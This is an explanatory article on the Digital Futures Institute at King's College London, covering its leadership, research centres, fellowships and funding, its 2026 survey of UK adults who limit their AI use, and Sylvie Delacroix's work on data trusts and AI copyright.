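# The Digital Futures Institute at King's College London and its work on AI policy

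## What the Institute is and how it fits into King's

The Digital Futures Institute at King's College London studies how people live with technology, including AI. It funds short fellowships, runs courses, puts on public events and brings together four research centres. Its leadership group includes professors of computer science, biological psychiatry, nursing policy and medieval history. Two other British bodies with similar names, the Bristol Digital Futures Institute and the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics, are not part of King's.

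The Institute's central claim is that problems which usually get technical fixes are also human and social problems. King's College London describes them in *How can we live well with new and emerging technologies?* as challenges "that require other ways of knowing, making and responding". For example, a company might use AI to predict which employees will make good leaders, and women might complain that the software passes them over. An engineer could compare the error rates for men and women and adjust the model to make them equal. But an "error" here means a prediction that differs from the company's past judgements about who led well. If those judgements favoured men, the software can pass the test and still favour men. Someone also has to ask what the company means by a good leader, which can't be answered by adjusting the model.

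Elisabeth Kelan, a professor of leadership and organisation, held an Institute fellowship in 2025-26. According to King's College London's *Institute Fellows 2025-26*, her project examines how people imagine leadership, how digital tools recognise current leaders and predict future ones, and what part gender plays in each. Her co-investigator, Helen Yannakoudakis, works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

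King's College London lists among the Institute's questions how to build an understanding of discrimination, culture and ethics into coding from the start. Few researchers who study bias in AI would dispute the need for this. The Institute can change who joins a project and when, but showing that an early mix of people produces better technology would require comparing projects with and without one.

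### Founding and leadership

Sources differ on whether the Institute was founded in 2022 or 2023. Marion Thain, a professor of culture and technology, founded it and led it from 2022 to 2024, according to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed Chair-Director of the Digital Futures Institute* (2024). *Dr Marco Davare joins Digital Futures Institute as Director of Research* (King's College London, 2026) gives the founding year as 2023, as does *Digital Futures Institute, King's College London*, an entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national register of research bodies. The Institute launched publicly on 27 April 2023 with an afternoon of talks in Bush House (Digital Futures Institute, 2023). The Faculty of Arts and Humanities hosted the event and launched a sister body, the Global Cultures Institute, on the same day.

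Thain began the work in 2022, and the Institute opened in 2023 and named its first fellows that July. The Digital Futures Institute's *Annual Report 2023-24* treats that academic year as the first full year of operation. In 2023 Thain was also executive dean of the Faculty of Arts and Humanities, and the Institute's early awards went to that faculty's staff. The Institute later extended its reach to all nine faculties of King's.

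Kate Devlin became Chair-Director on 1 January 2025, when Thain left to lead the Edinburgh Futures Institute. Devlin is Professor of Artificial Intelligence & Society in the Department of Digital Humanities, and she studies how and why people react to technologies. She had held one of the Institute's first fellowships.

Marco Davare became Director of Research in July 2026, succeeding Steven Connor, who had run the research side since 2023. Davare is a neurophysiologist who has used brain stimulation and virtual reality to study how the brain controls skilled hand movements. The Institute began in an arts faculty, and a scientist now sets its research strategy. Davare has said he wants the strategy to connect health, human, social and technology research across King's. He also runs the research half of the fellowship scheme and supports the centres.

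### The four centres and King's Digital Lab

The Centre for Attention Studies, which works on distraction, now goes by two names. King's also has a Centre for the Ecologies of Attention and Perception, whose members study how digital technologies and social infrastructures shape attention, with one strand comparing human and machine perception. King's describes this newer centre as part of both the Institute and a Centre for Attention Studies that it runs with the University of Edinburgh. That probably explains why some lists of the Institute's four centres give the old name and others the new one.

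The Centre for Digital Culture promotes research and public engagement on digital culture. Jonathan Gray, a specialist in critical infrastructure studies, co-directs it. The Centre for Technology and the Body covers the relations between technology, bodies and health. One of its co-directors, Rachael Kent, is also, in her own name, the class representative in the legal action Kent v Apple.

The Centre for Data Futures became the Institute's fourth centre during 2023-24, the year the other three shared the pilot fellowships. Its director is the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix. The centre studies how to govern data, including data trusts and copyright, and is the closest of the four to AI policy.

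King's Digital Lab is an affiliate of the Institute rather than one of its four centres. It is the research software engineering department of the Faculty of Arts and Humanities, and its staff build software for academic projects. One of its AI projects, iREAL, aims to produce a model for developing responsible AI in libraries that want to include knowledge from Indigenous communities, according to King's College London. The project's full name begins "Inclusive Requirements Elicitation"; requirements elicitation is the stage at which developers find out what a system has to do. The lab names the Institute as the funder of a 2025-26 pilot on tangible programming with researchers in education and informatics.

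### How the fellowships work

The fellowship scheme is the Institute's main way of starting new research. The call for the 2026-27 round opened in September 2025. King's College London's *Reimagining tomorrow* (2025) reports that two months earlier the Institute held an "unconference" for 50 academics from across King's, who set the agenda themselves, and that it planned a workshop on 10 September to develop the resulting ideas.

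Applicants for fellowships are mostly King's academics. The first round was a faculty scheme, and *Arts & Humanities 2023 Institute Fellows announced* (King's College London, 2023) names six fellows from the Faculty of Arts and Humanities, three for each of the two new institutes. The Institute opened the next round to the whole university. A project typically has a principal investigator, who leads it, and a co-investigator from another field. The Institute wants each pair to combine the arts, humanities or social sciences with science or engineering. It announces the winners some months before the academic year begins, and they then join the Institute for six months.

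The expected result of a fellowship depends on its type. A research fellow usually prepares a bid for outside money. Brian Kavanagh, who studied how digital technology might bring new audiences to classical music, planned to ask the Arts and Humanities Research Council for between £500,000 and £1 million. Btihaj Ajana said she would use her fellowship to develop a grant proposal on biometrics. When a fellowship ends in a grant application, the findings come later, if a funder agrees to pay for the work. Education fellows design courses, often short ones for professionals. Some projects are also meant to produce open-source tools or policy recommendations.

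The Institute has made 22 fellowship awards in four rounds:

| Cohort | Projects | Projects that study or use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | 3 | *Creative and Humanistic AI* (Devlin) |
| 2024-25 | 4 | *Engines of Attention*, on machine vision and film (Daniel Chávez Heras and Zoran Cvetkovic); *Environmental Intelligences*, on environmental AI (Gray and Elena Simperl) |
| 2025-26 | 11 | *Generative Co-Inquiry*, on generative AI in social media research (Liliana Bounegru and Oana Cocarascu); *The Praxis-Belief Continuum*, on international law (Niccolò Ridi and Sanjay Modgil); *Digital Pathways to Inclusive Democracies* (Amrita Dhillon and Grammateia Kotsialou); Kelan and Yannakoudakis on leadership |
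| 2026-27 | 4 | None with AI as its main subject |

The scheme grew quickly and then shrank back. The third cohort was the largest to date, according to King's College London in *Digital Futures Institute announces eleven new Fellows for 2025-26* (2025), and the fourth is about a third of its size. Astrid Van den Bossche's set of courses on digital childhoods is in both the last two cohorts, so the 22 awards cover 21 projects.

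The AI projects vary in how closely they relate to policy. Bounegru and Cocarascu set out to review how researchers use generative AI on social media data and where it misclassifies posts or invents content, and planned to try it on topics such as health misinformation. Ridi and Modgil work on customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and what they believe the law obliges them to do. Evidence of both is scattered across many documents. Ridi and Modgil want to analyse it with machine learning and put the results on an open platform, which could help smaller states that lack large legal teams. Dhillon and Kotsialou combine AI analysis with voting systems that run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to study how inequality affects trust in democracy. Most of these projects use AI as a research tool and are not mainly concerned with rules for AI.

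King's College London announced four projects in *Digital Futures Institute announces new Fellows for 2026-2027* (2026), none of which is directly about AI. Kent's project deals in part with algorithms that recommend content, and the economist Santiago Sanchez-Pages is designing a course that uses science fiction to discuss automation and work. Nine of the eleven projects in 2025-26 had at least one co-investigator, but King's named only one person for each of the four in 2026-27. Three of these fellows are from the Department of Digital Humanities and one is from the Department of Political Economy.

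In 2022-23, the Institute also gave microgrants of up to £1,500 to twelve projects on its theme, including Rush Stewart's on algorithmic fairness and Christopher Holliday's on AI in filmmaking.

### Money, and the place of Responsible AI UK

King's has published two annual reports on the Institute, for 2023-24 and 2024-25. In the first, the Digital Futures Institute reported £5.4 million in research grant income and £150,000 in pledges from donors. It also reported that income from its new professional courses, which it runs with the company FourthRev, had beaten the target by more than 400%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the report doesn't give the target or the income in pounds. It does report that 344 people had taken or were taking the product management course, and 107 the user interface design course.

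The £5.4 million is connected to Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national programme of research on how to develop and use AI responsibly. In June 2023, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, awarded £31 million to the consortium behind the programme, as it announced in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. The money came through UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, and UKRI later added £4 million. The University of Southampton leads the programme, and seven other universities, including King's, take part.

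RAi UK passes much of its money on to other research teams. Three large projects shared £10.5 million, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. One deals with AI in law enforcement and another with the limits of large language models in medicine and law. The third is building tools that let people without technical training audit AI systems.

King's share is £5 million. Devlin leads the King's part of the programme, which King's College London described in *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023). Caitlin Bentley and Sana Khareghani from the Department of Informatics and the surgeon Prokar Dasgupta are also involved. Devlin initially led the programme's creative and outreach work. RAi UK now lists her as deputy chair for public engagement, outreach and policy, with Khareghani as chair.

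At King's, the programme is based in the Faculty of Arts and Humanities and the Institute, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. That does not make RAi UK's output the Institute's. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists thirteen authors for its response to the government's consultation on copyright and AI, including Devlin, and most of them are from elsewhere.

The Institute did not break down its £5.4 million, so the share that comes from this £5 million RAi UK award depends on what it counted. If it counted the whole award, RAi UK makes up about 93% of the total, leaving £400,000 for the other successes in the same report. That seems too little, because they include Fay Bound Alberti's Future Leaders Fellowship, a UKRI award that supports a researcher for several years. If the Institute counted one year's worth of a five-year award, RAi UK accounts for about £1 million,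 less than a fifth of the total. The published figures do not show which it counted. Either way, King's shares the £5 million among several departments, so the Institute does not have all of it to spend.

Devlin's fellowship cannot have led to the RAi UK grant, although the Institute's account of the pilot fellowships puts her successful bid beside the other two fellows' projects, as if it had. King's announced the RAi UK money on 14 June 2023, five weeks before it named her as a fellow, and her six-month fellowship ran from January to June 2024. The fellowship may well have given her time to work on the grant, though.

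### The Institute's neighbours at King's

The King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence is the unit most like the Digital Futures Institute. It connects people who work on AI anywhere in the university. It has two representatives from each faculty on its steering group and had 105 affiliates by July 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It divides its field into core AI (the technical methods), applications such as radiology, and implications such as ethics and law.

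The Digital Futures Institute's remit overlaps with that of the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Digital Futures Institute covers all of technology, with people as the starting point, while the AI institute covers all of AI, including engineering. Both therefore cover AI's effects on people, and they draw on some of the same staff. Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture, was the first case study in the AI institute's report on its affiliates, and she later became a co-investigator on a Digital Futures Institute fellowship about automation in shipping. Both institutes' 2024 reports also list Devlin's part in RAi UK among the year's achievements, so adding the two lists together would count the same work twice.

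The Policy Institute, another separate unit, studies public policy and runs large surveys of public attitudes. The Digital Futures Institute came closer to this kind of work in July 2026, when it published a report on people who limit their use of AI.

The Institute's relation to the Department of Digital Humanities is different, because the department employs many of the people whose work appears under the Institute's name. Devlin, Kent, Gray and Bounegru all belong to the department. Three of the four project leads in 2024-25 came from it, as King's College London's *Digital Futures Institute announces four Institute Fellowship projects for 2024-25* (2024) shows, and so did three of the four in 2026-27. The Institute gives these scholars time, a little money and colleagues from other fields. It is often hard to say whether one of their papers belongs to the Institute or to the department,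 and many of them would have written much of their work without the Institute.

The Institute is linked to the law school, the Dickson Poon School of Law, mainly through Delacroix, who holds the school's Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law and directs the Centre for Data Futures. The centre produced its 2026 brief on copyright jointly with King's Information and Intellectual Property Hub and researchers at Sciences Po in Paris (King's College London, 2026).

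King's agreement with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science & Technology (KAIST) shows the same layering. The memorandum of understanding, signed in June 2026, covers joint research and exchanges, with a first focus on digital research methods, digital culture and the place of science and technology in society. The two universities also plan to jointly develop teaching materials and exchange students. The agreement grew out of KAIST's contacts with the Department of Digital Humanities and the Centre for Digital Culture at King's, as Gray (2026) recounts in *new partnership with KAIST (Korea Advanced Institute of Science & Technology)*.

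Bounegru and colleagues at KAIST and Seoul National University were already studying how apps, platforms and AI are changing South Korea's digital media, and researchers from KAIST had presented joint work on the use of AI in hiring. Mapping the Arts and Humanities lists KAIST as a partner of the Digital Futures Institute. The memorandum is between the two universities, and a department and one of the Institute's centres did the work behind it at King's.

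## The 2026 survey of people who limit their use of AI

In July 2026 the Institute and RAi UK published a survey of how people in the UK feel about AI and why some hold back from using it. In the survey, 42% of adults said they deliberately limit how much AI they use. Kate Devlin wrote the report with Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, and two colleagues from King's, Dylan Orchard and Oriane Peter.

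The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults between 12 and 15 June. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as initial findings and also draws on an invitation-only roundtable about "friction, rejection, and resistance", held at King's on 24 February.

Friction here means the delays and checks that slow a process down. In its announcement of the roundtable, RAi UK argued that AI can do harm by removing them. For example, a clerk who takes a day over a benefits claim may notice a mistake that nobody would have time to catch if software decided the claim at once. The announcement also cited a poll by the communications firm Edelman in which 46% of UK respondents said they reject AI. The organisers were therefore looking at resistance to AI four months before the survey, which probably influenced its questions.

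### What people said about using AI

According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70% of adults think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. The survey also found that 52% think AI has more risks than benefits, while 34% think the opposite. Only 29% have positive feelings about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the NHS.

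"Limiting" AI use covers a wide range of behaviour, from using a chatbot every day at work but never telling it about your health to trying it once and giving up. King's College London points out that some of the 42% are positive about AI, so the figure does not measure how many people reject it.

The most common reason for limiting use was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for current ways of working (22%). The press release doesn't give the base for these percentages. If the base is all adults, about seven in ten of the people who limit their use cited privacy, security and compliance. If the base is only people who limit their use, most of them did not cite this reason, and those who did make up only 12% of adults. The press release attributes the limiting "largely" to privacy and security, which fits better if the base is all adults.

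The wording of both reasons suggests the question was at least partly about work. "Compliance" usually means following rules, and an employee who keeps client records out of a chatbot because her company forbids it may not object to AI herself.

Accounts of the survey differ on whether people avoid AI because they lack the skills to use it. According to the press release, "it isn't because they lack the skills". Roar News, the King's student newspaper, reported in *The Imminent Burst* that people commonly reject AI because it doesn't work the way they would like or because they don't know how to write good prompts. Devlin and colleagues write that rejection is "not simply due to lack of skills", which is compatible with the newspaper's report. Lack of skill could be a common reason even if fewer people cite it than the 22% who prefer their current way of working.

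The press release therefore seems to overstate the finding. The responses from Gen Z (people born from about 1997) give some support to the weaker version, because this group is overwhelmingly confident in its ability to use AI but still more likely than older people to limit its use. Training would help people who can't write a prompt, but would do little for those who worry about where their data goes.

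### Whether opinion has become more negative

King's compared the June 2026 results with figures from October 2023. Over that time, the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who see more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%.

The earlier figures probably come from the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, commissioned before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Deltapoll also carried out that survey, in the same month, and asked people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It covered nine countries and had 1,090 respondents in the UK, about half as many as the 2026 survey.

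The smaller sample makes the comparison less certain. For a figure near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.2 points with 2,055 respondents and 3.0 points with 1,090. The margin on the difference between two independent surveys is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(2.2² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.7 points

A rise of four points only just exceeds the margin of error. If the 2023 survey had been as large as the later one, the margin would have been about 3 points. Both calculations assume simple random samples. Pollsters weight their data to match the population, which usually makes estimates less precise. If weighting increased the variance by a fifth, which would not be unusual, the margin would reach 4 points. The published percentages are also rounded, so the difference between the two results before rounding could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points.

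The fall from 38% to 34% is not separate evidence, because it comes from the same question. In both years 14% of people gave neither answer, so the share giving one answer fell by as much as the share giving the other rose. The 2023 survey also asked about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If those questions came first, they may have made people more pessimistic in 2023, in which case the real change since then would be larger.

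On its own, the comparison is modest evidence that opinion has become more negative. It gets some support from the UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, which found in 2023 that the public was becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as people's experience of it grew. Devlin's statement that anti-AI sentiment "seems to be on the rise" is about as strong a claim as the data supports.

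### How other surveys compare

The Policy Institute at King's published two surveys on AI in May 2026. *AI and the Future of Work* (King's College London, 2026) reports the results of a survey about jobs. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) covers chatbots as a source of health advice and AI in the NHS. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), published in July, reports an Oxford Internet Institute survey about chatbots such as ChatGPT.

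| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | General view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | June 2026 | 2,055 UK adults | 52% see more risks than benefits; 34% see more benefits |
| King's College London, on work | April 2026 | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over | 41% agree that AI has more disadvantages than advantages; 19% disagree |
| King's College London, on healthcare | March 2026 | 2,093 UK adults | 37% support the use of AI in clinical decisions; 38% oppose it |
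| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults | 77% are enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots; 70% are concerned about the risks |

The work survey recorded a smaller share of negative answers than the pushback report, 41% compared with 52%. Much of the difference is probably because the work survey let people say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, and a third did. Negative answers clearly outnumber positive ones in both surveys.

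The Oxford result is harder to reconcile with the pushback report, because the Oxford respondents were more likely to expect chatbots to do more good than harm. But Enock and Margetts asked only about chatbots, while "AI" can also make people think of facial recognition or job losses. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Prolific matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but 59% of the respondents had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. People like this are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average adult.

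The Oxford figures do support one of Devlin's main points, that the public doesn't divide neatly into people for and against AI. If 77% are enthusiastic and 70% are concerned, at least 47% must be both. A question that makes people choose between risks and benefits doesn't show this overlap.

The work survey also partly supports the finding that people feel unable to avoid AI. Of its respondents, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on AI, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in future. So at least 22% would prefer to avoid AI but did not say they would go without it.

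### Why use and worry can rise together

Gen Z are more likely than Millennials or Boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. Roar News reported that a majority of Gen Z see more risks than benefits, and that Millennials were the generation least uncomfortable with AI. Gen Z and Millennials tended to choose the words "confident" and "excited" to describe their feelings, while Boomers were more likely to choose "angry" and "nervous".

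Stilgoe argued that these results contradict a common assumption of technology companies, that the people who know a product best will like it most.

Differences between generations are less certain than the figures for all adults, because each group is small. The healthcare survey, which was almost the same size, had 222 respondents aged 18 to 24 and 356 aged 25 to 34. If Deltapoll's sample was similar, it included about 400 Gen Z adults, and any figure for them has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

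Heavy users might also report more limiting because they have more use to limit. A retired man who has never opened a chatbot may well answer that he doesn't limit his use. A student who uses one every day makes repeated choices about it, such as asking it to explain a theory but writing the essay herself. Some of the gap between generations may come from this rather than from stronger objections among the young.

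Using AI can also give people reasons to worry about it. In a December 2025 poll, Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, 60% of those who used AI for legal, financial or personal advice were concerned about its accuracy, and 75% about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions. In the healthcare survey, a quarter of 18- to 24-year-olds who had used chatbots for health said it had been bad for their mental health, the highest share of any age group.

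People may also find AI useful for themselves and still think it bad for society. Of those who had used chatbots for health advice, 53% thought it had been good for their own mental health. Among the public as a whole, 31% thought such use was good for people's mental health and 42% thought it was bad. A student may use AI because her classmates do, while wishing that none of them had it. One respondent to the Deltapoll survey wrote that "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing".

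AI use can therefore grow even if people aren't enthusiastic about it, especially when employers adopt it or companies build it into software that people already have. But people answered the pushback survey only once, so it can't show whether individuals became more worried as they used AI more. To find that out, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly over several years.

In other surveys, people who are more familiar with AI are sometimes more comfortable with it. In the healthcare survey, 8% of people said that a GP or other professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them. Of this group, 54% had been comfortable with it, while only 24% of everyone else said they would be. Only 171 people had this experience, and a doctor may be more likely to use a chatbot openly with a patient who seems relaxed about it. Even so, the result goes against any general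 rule that people like AI less the more they see of it.

Young people are not consistently more negative about AI either. In the work survey, 47% of university students thought AI was positive for the UK, against 28% of the public. In *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, Forrest (2026) found that 60% of teenagers used generative AI and 66% were not worried about AI. Yet 18- to 24-year-olds were the age group most opposed to AI in clinical decisions (49%, against 36% of people aged 65 and over). They were also much less likely than the over-65s to insist that a professional must always review AI's decisions about their care (21% against 47%). Young people's views seem to depend heavily on what the AI is for and how the pollster asks.

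### The argument about consent

Devlin concluded from the survey that people need meaningful ways to consent to AI, including the ability to choose when it is applied and "how they can opt out where it matters". The reasoning is that people can't consent to something they can't refuse, and most people think they would struggle to avoid AI.

The point about refusal is sound but limited. A patient who signs a form because she will get no treatment otherwise hasn't freely consented. But many legitimate practices don't depend on individual consent. Banks use software to check card payments for fraud, and if customers could opt out of the checks, thieves could too. Supporters of an opt-out therefore have to show, for each use of AI, that consent is the right test. In other cases, a law that Parliament has debated or a regulator's approval may be enough.

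The 70% figure measures what people believe about AI, and they can be wrong. In the healthcare survey, the public's average guess was that 39% of GPs use AI to help make clinical decisions. The true figure was 8%, according to a 2025 survey of GPs. People can also underestimate the use of AI, because they often don't know when it is involved. The Policy Institute cites a Patients Association finding that only one in ten patients reports getting clear information about the use of AI in their treatment.

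Whether the 70% are right also depends on what counts as exposure to AI. Most people can decline to open a chatbot. AI summaries are much harder to avoid because, as Enock and Margetts note, they appear in search results whether or not the user wants them. A job applicant may not know that software has scored her CV. Of these three kinds of exposure, CV scoring has the most serious consequences for her, but an overall exposure figure counts it together with search summaries.

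An opt-out may not be practical, even where AI is hard to avoid and consent matters. The healthcare survey asked about four uses of AI in the NHS, and for each one between 58% and 63% of people said patients should be told in advance and be able to opt out. One was a tool that listens to an appointment and writes a summary. A doctor can switch that off and type the notes herself. Another was a tool that orders the queue for treatment. If some patients opted out, staff would have to rank them by hand and fit them in among the patients ranked by the software. Support for an opt-out was almost the same in both cases, though the question didn't mention any cost or delay.

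Devlin's phrase "where it matters" allows for such distinctions, but somebody still has to decide where it matters. For the queue, telling patients about the software and letting them ask a nurse to check their place would probably work better than an opt-out.

There is still a practical reason to give people a choice where that is easy to do. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) reported that 65% of UK adults would support AI diagnosis if people had a choice about it, while roughly two-thirds were opposed if it was forced on them. Patients might therefore be more likely to accept AI if hospitals let them refuse it.

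### What the law gives people

UK law gives people some rights over automated decisions, but usually not the right to refuse them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules for significant decisions that software takes without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, as when a lender turns down a loan.

Before the Act, organisations could leave such decisions to software only if a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. They can now do so in most cases, as long as they give people information about the decision and let them give their side, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

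A rejected borrower can therefore ask for a person to look at her case, but she can't usually insist that a person decide it from the start. If a bank employee seriously considers the software's score and then makes the decision himself, these safeguards don't apply. People also have a more general right to object to some uses of their personal data, but an organisation can override an objection if it has compelling grounds.

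Healthcare is similar. According to King's College London, the NHS has no duty to offer patients an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians deliver care. It must tell patients if AI processes their personal data, but for most tools a privacy notice on a website is enough. Patients can refuse to let the NHS use their confidential information for research and planning through the National Data Opt-Out.

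The rules on automated decisions also do not cover much of what the 70% may have had in mind, such as AI summaries in search results and chatbots built into office software. Devlin's proposal would therefore need new law or voluntary action by companies and public bodies. It also runs counter to the 2025 Act, which made explicit consent less important for automated decisions.

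## Data governance and copyright

An opt-out like the one Devlin proposes leaves each person to deal alone with the organisation that holds their data. Sylvie Delacroix, who directs the Centre for Data Futures, has long argued that people would do better to act together. Her best-known proposal is the data trust, which she developed with Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. In 2026 the Centre used similar reasoning in a policy brief about artists, writers and others whose work AI companies use to train their models.

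### How a data trust works

In a data trust, people pool the rights they have over their data, and trustees exercise those rights for them. Lawrence suggested the idea in a 2016 newspaper article, and Delacroix and Lawrence's *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) set out how it could work in law. Delacroix was then at the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute, so the original proposal did not come from King's.

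Delacroix and Lawrence were concerned that people hardly use their data rights. They cite a study in which some large organisations said nobody had ever asked to see their own data, although people had had this right for more than fifteen years. Using these rights takes time and some legal knowledge, and one person's request gives a company little reason to change what it does.

Suppose a company wants GP records to train a model that detects early signs of bowel cancer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on which UK data protection law is still modelled, a patient can ask for a copy of her data and, in some circumstances, demand its erasure. She also has a right to portability, which lets her get some of her data in a form that another computer system can read. This right covers only data that she provided, and only where the organisation relies on her consent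 or a contract. GP practices usually rely on their public duty to provide care, so portability probably wouldn't let her move her medical record. A health data trust would therefore need the practices to cooperate.

To join, the patient chooses a trust whose terms she agrees with and authorises its trustees to use her rights. One trust might support any medical research, another only research by the NHS, and a third might try to earn its members as much money as possible. The records can stay with the GP practice while the trustees decide who may use them.

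The trustees owe their members undivided loyalty, which is a stricter duty than taking reasonable care. They can receive a salary, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the members. A trustee who owned shares in the cancer-detection company would have such a conflict. If members sue, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust.

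For the same reason, Delacroix and Lawrence reject a proposal by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin that technology companies should themselves owe a duty of loyalty to their users. A company that makes money from people's data also has to serve its shareholders. Balkin wanted to keep the duty narrow so that companies could still make money from data. A narrow duty would be easier for companies to accept but would benefit their users less.

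In the cancer example, the trustees would negotiate with the company and might let it analyse the records only inside a secure NHS system, forbid it to identify patients, and require it to publish how well the model works for different ethnic groups. If the company rejected these terms, it would lose access to every member's records. One patient's refusal would make no difference to the model, but 200,000 refusals might make it impossible to train. The trustees could also check whether the company keeps its promises, which hardly any patient could do alone.

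A member can move to another trust or leave, and the trustees can ask the company to erase her data. Erasure is the weakest part of the scheme in medical research, because the GDPR lets researchers keep data if erasing it would seriously impair their work, and deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Leaving mainly protects the patient against future uses of her data, so she needs to judge the trust's terms before training starts. That may still be better than current practice, in which researchers often ask patients for consent just as they face a serious diagnosis.

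### What became of the pilots

Delacroix and Lawrence tried to put the idea into practice through the Data Trusts Initiative, which they co-chaired. Cambridge launched it in October 2020 with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, according to the university's *New Data Trusts Initiative will spearhead community-focused data governance*. The initiative announced its first two pilots in March 2022 (Gardner, 2022) and later added a third on GP records. All three pilots predate the Centre for Data Futures.

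In *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, King's College London describes the 2022 pilots as the world's first data trust pilots. But the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, had already run three pilots under that name, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. Tech Monitor reported that they ended in March 2019. They seem to have been mainly about organisations sharing data with each other, so King's description is fair only if a data trust has to pool the rights of individuals.

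None of the initiative's three pilots seems to have produced a working trust. In the Devon fishing town of Brixham, two architects set out to help residents decide together how to use local data, such as health and environmental data. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) announced a year of events, workshops and a data competition, but it is unclear what came of them. The Born in Scotland pilot explored how to give pregnant women and their children a say in the use of data from a study of Scottish births. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* lists its published results as a blog, an animation and an infographic.

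The GP pilot produced the most evidence. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then looked after England's health data, announced it would collect patients' GP records for research and planning unless they opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital put the plan on hold. Devaney (2023), who led the pilot at the University of Manchester, warned that so many missing records could bias medical research. Opt-out rates ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out.

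Devaney's team surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people and held focus groups with 22. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients were generally willing to share their records if the NHS benefited, but distrusted companies that would profit. They wanted some control over who used the records and redress if something went wrong. Most liked the idea of a data trust, though some feared that it would end up with "a compliant board of trustees".

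The researchers recruited the focus groups through a Patients Association newsletter, and at least 10 of the 22 members had a professional or voluntary role in health or care, so other patients may be less interested. The pilot also wasn't meant to create a trust, so it can't show how many members would have joined one.

Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts or similar schemes or worked on related topics. Existing projects in other countries did many of the things that a data trust should do, but doing all of them remained difficult.

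### Objections to data trusts

Some lawyers doubt that data can be held in trust. A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute concluded that data isn't property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights, whether or not what those rights concern is property. For example, a solicitor who keeps a client's money in a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank rather than particular banknotes, and she can legally hold that right in trust.

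This answers the report well but leaves a harder problem, as Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints for them. In their reading, it does not let people hand over their rights to access, move or erase data. They think national legislation could change this without breaching EU law, because companies would have no new obligations. Without such legislation, trustees would lack the powers the scheme depends on.

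Redhead and colleagues propose a different legal form for GP records, the charitable incorporated organisation. It can sign contracts in its own name, and its members can elect and remove trustees. But under this form, the trustees owe their loyalty to the charity's beneficiaries, who would be the public as a whole and not just the patients who contributed records. Their duties could give them reason to approve a study that would help the public even if most contributors disliked it. Redhead and colleagues partly address this by writing into the charity's purpose that research must be "on terms acceptable to patients".

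It is also unclear who would pay for a data trust. Delacroix and Lawrence ask, without settling the matter, whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors, and who would pay for insurance, since a loyal trustee with no money can't compensate anyone for a data leak. Redhead and colleagues suggest charging researchers for access, with higher fees for companies. That might cover the costs, but a trust that depends on fees has a reason to approve requests, and its best customers would be the companies that patients trust least. Public funding would avoid this, though people who opted out because they distrusted the government's plans might not see a publicly funded trust as independent.

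The scheme also needs many members, because the trustees' bargaining power comes from numbers. Delacroix and Lawrence expect interest to be low at first and worry that only well-informed people would join. Their suggestions include making large companies tell people that data trusts exist, and placing people in a publicly funded default trust unless they choose a different one, much as employers enrol staff in pensions. Participants at a 2019 workshop on the proposal saw both risks and merits in default membership, according to The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's *Data Trusts* (2019).

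A default trust would solve the problem of numbers. But like the GP data plan that a million people rejected, it would let someone else decide about people's data unless they took action. Delacroix and Lawrence are rightly cautious about it. The mass opt-out shows that many people will act when they object strongly, and that opting out can work. It is weaker evidence that they would join a trust, which means comparing terms and having confidence in the trustees.

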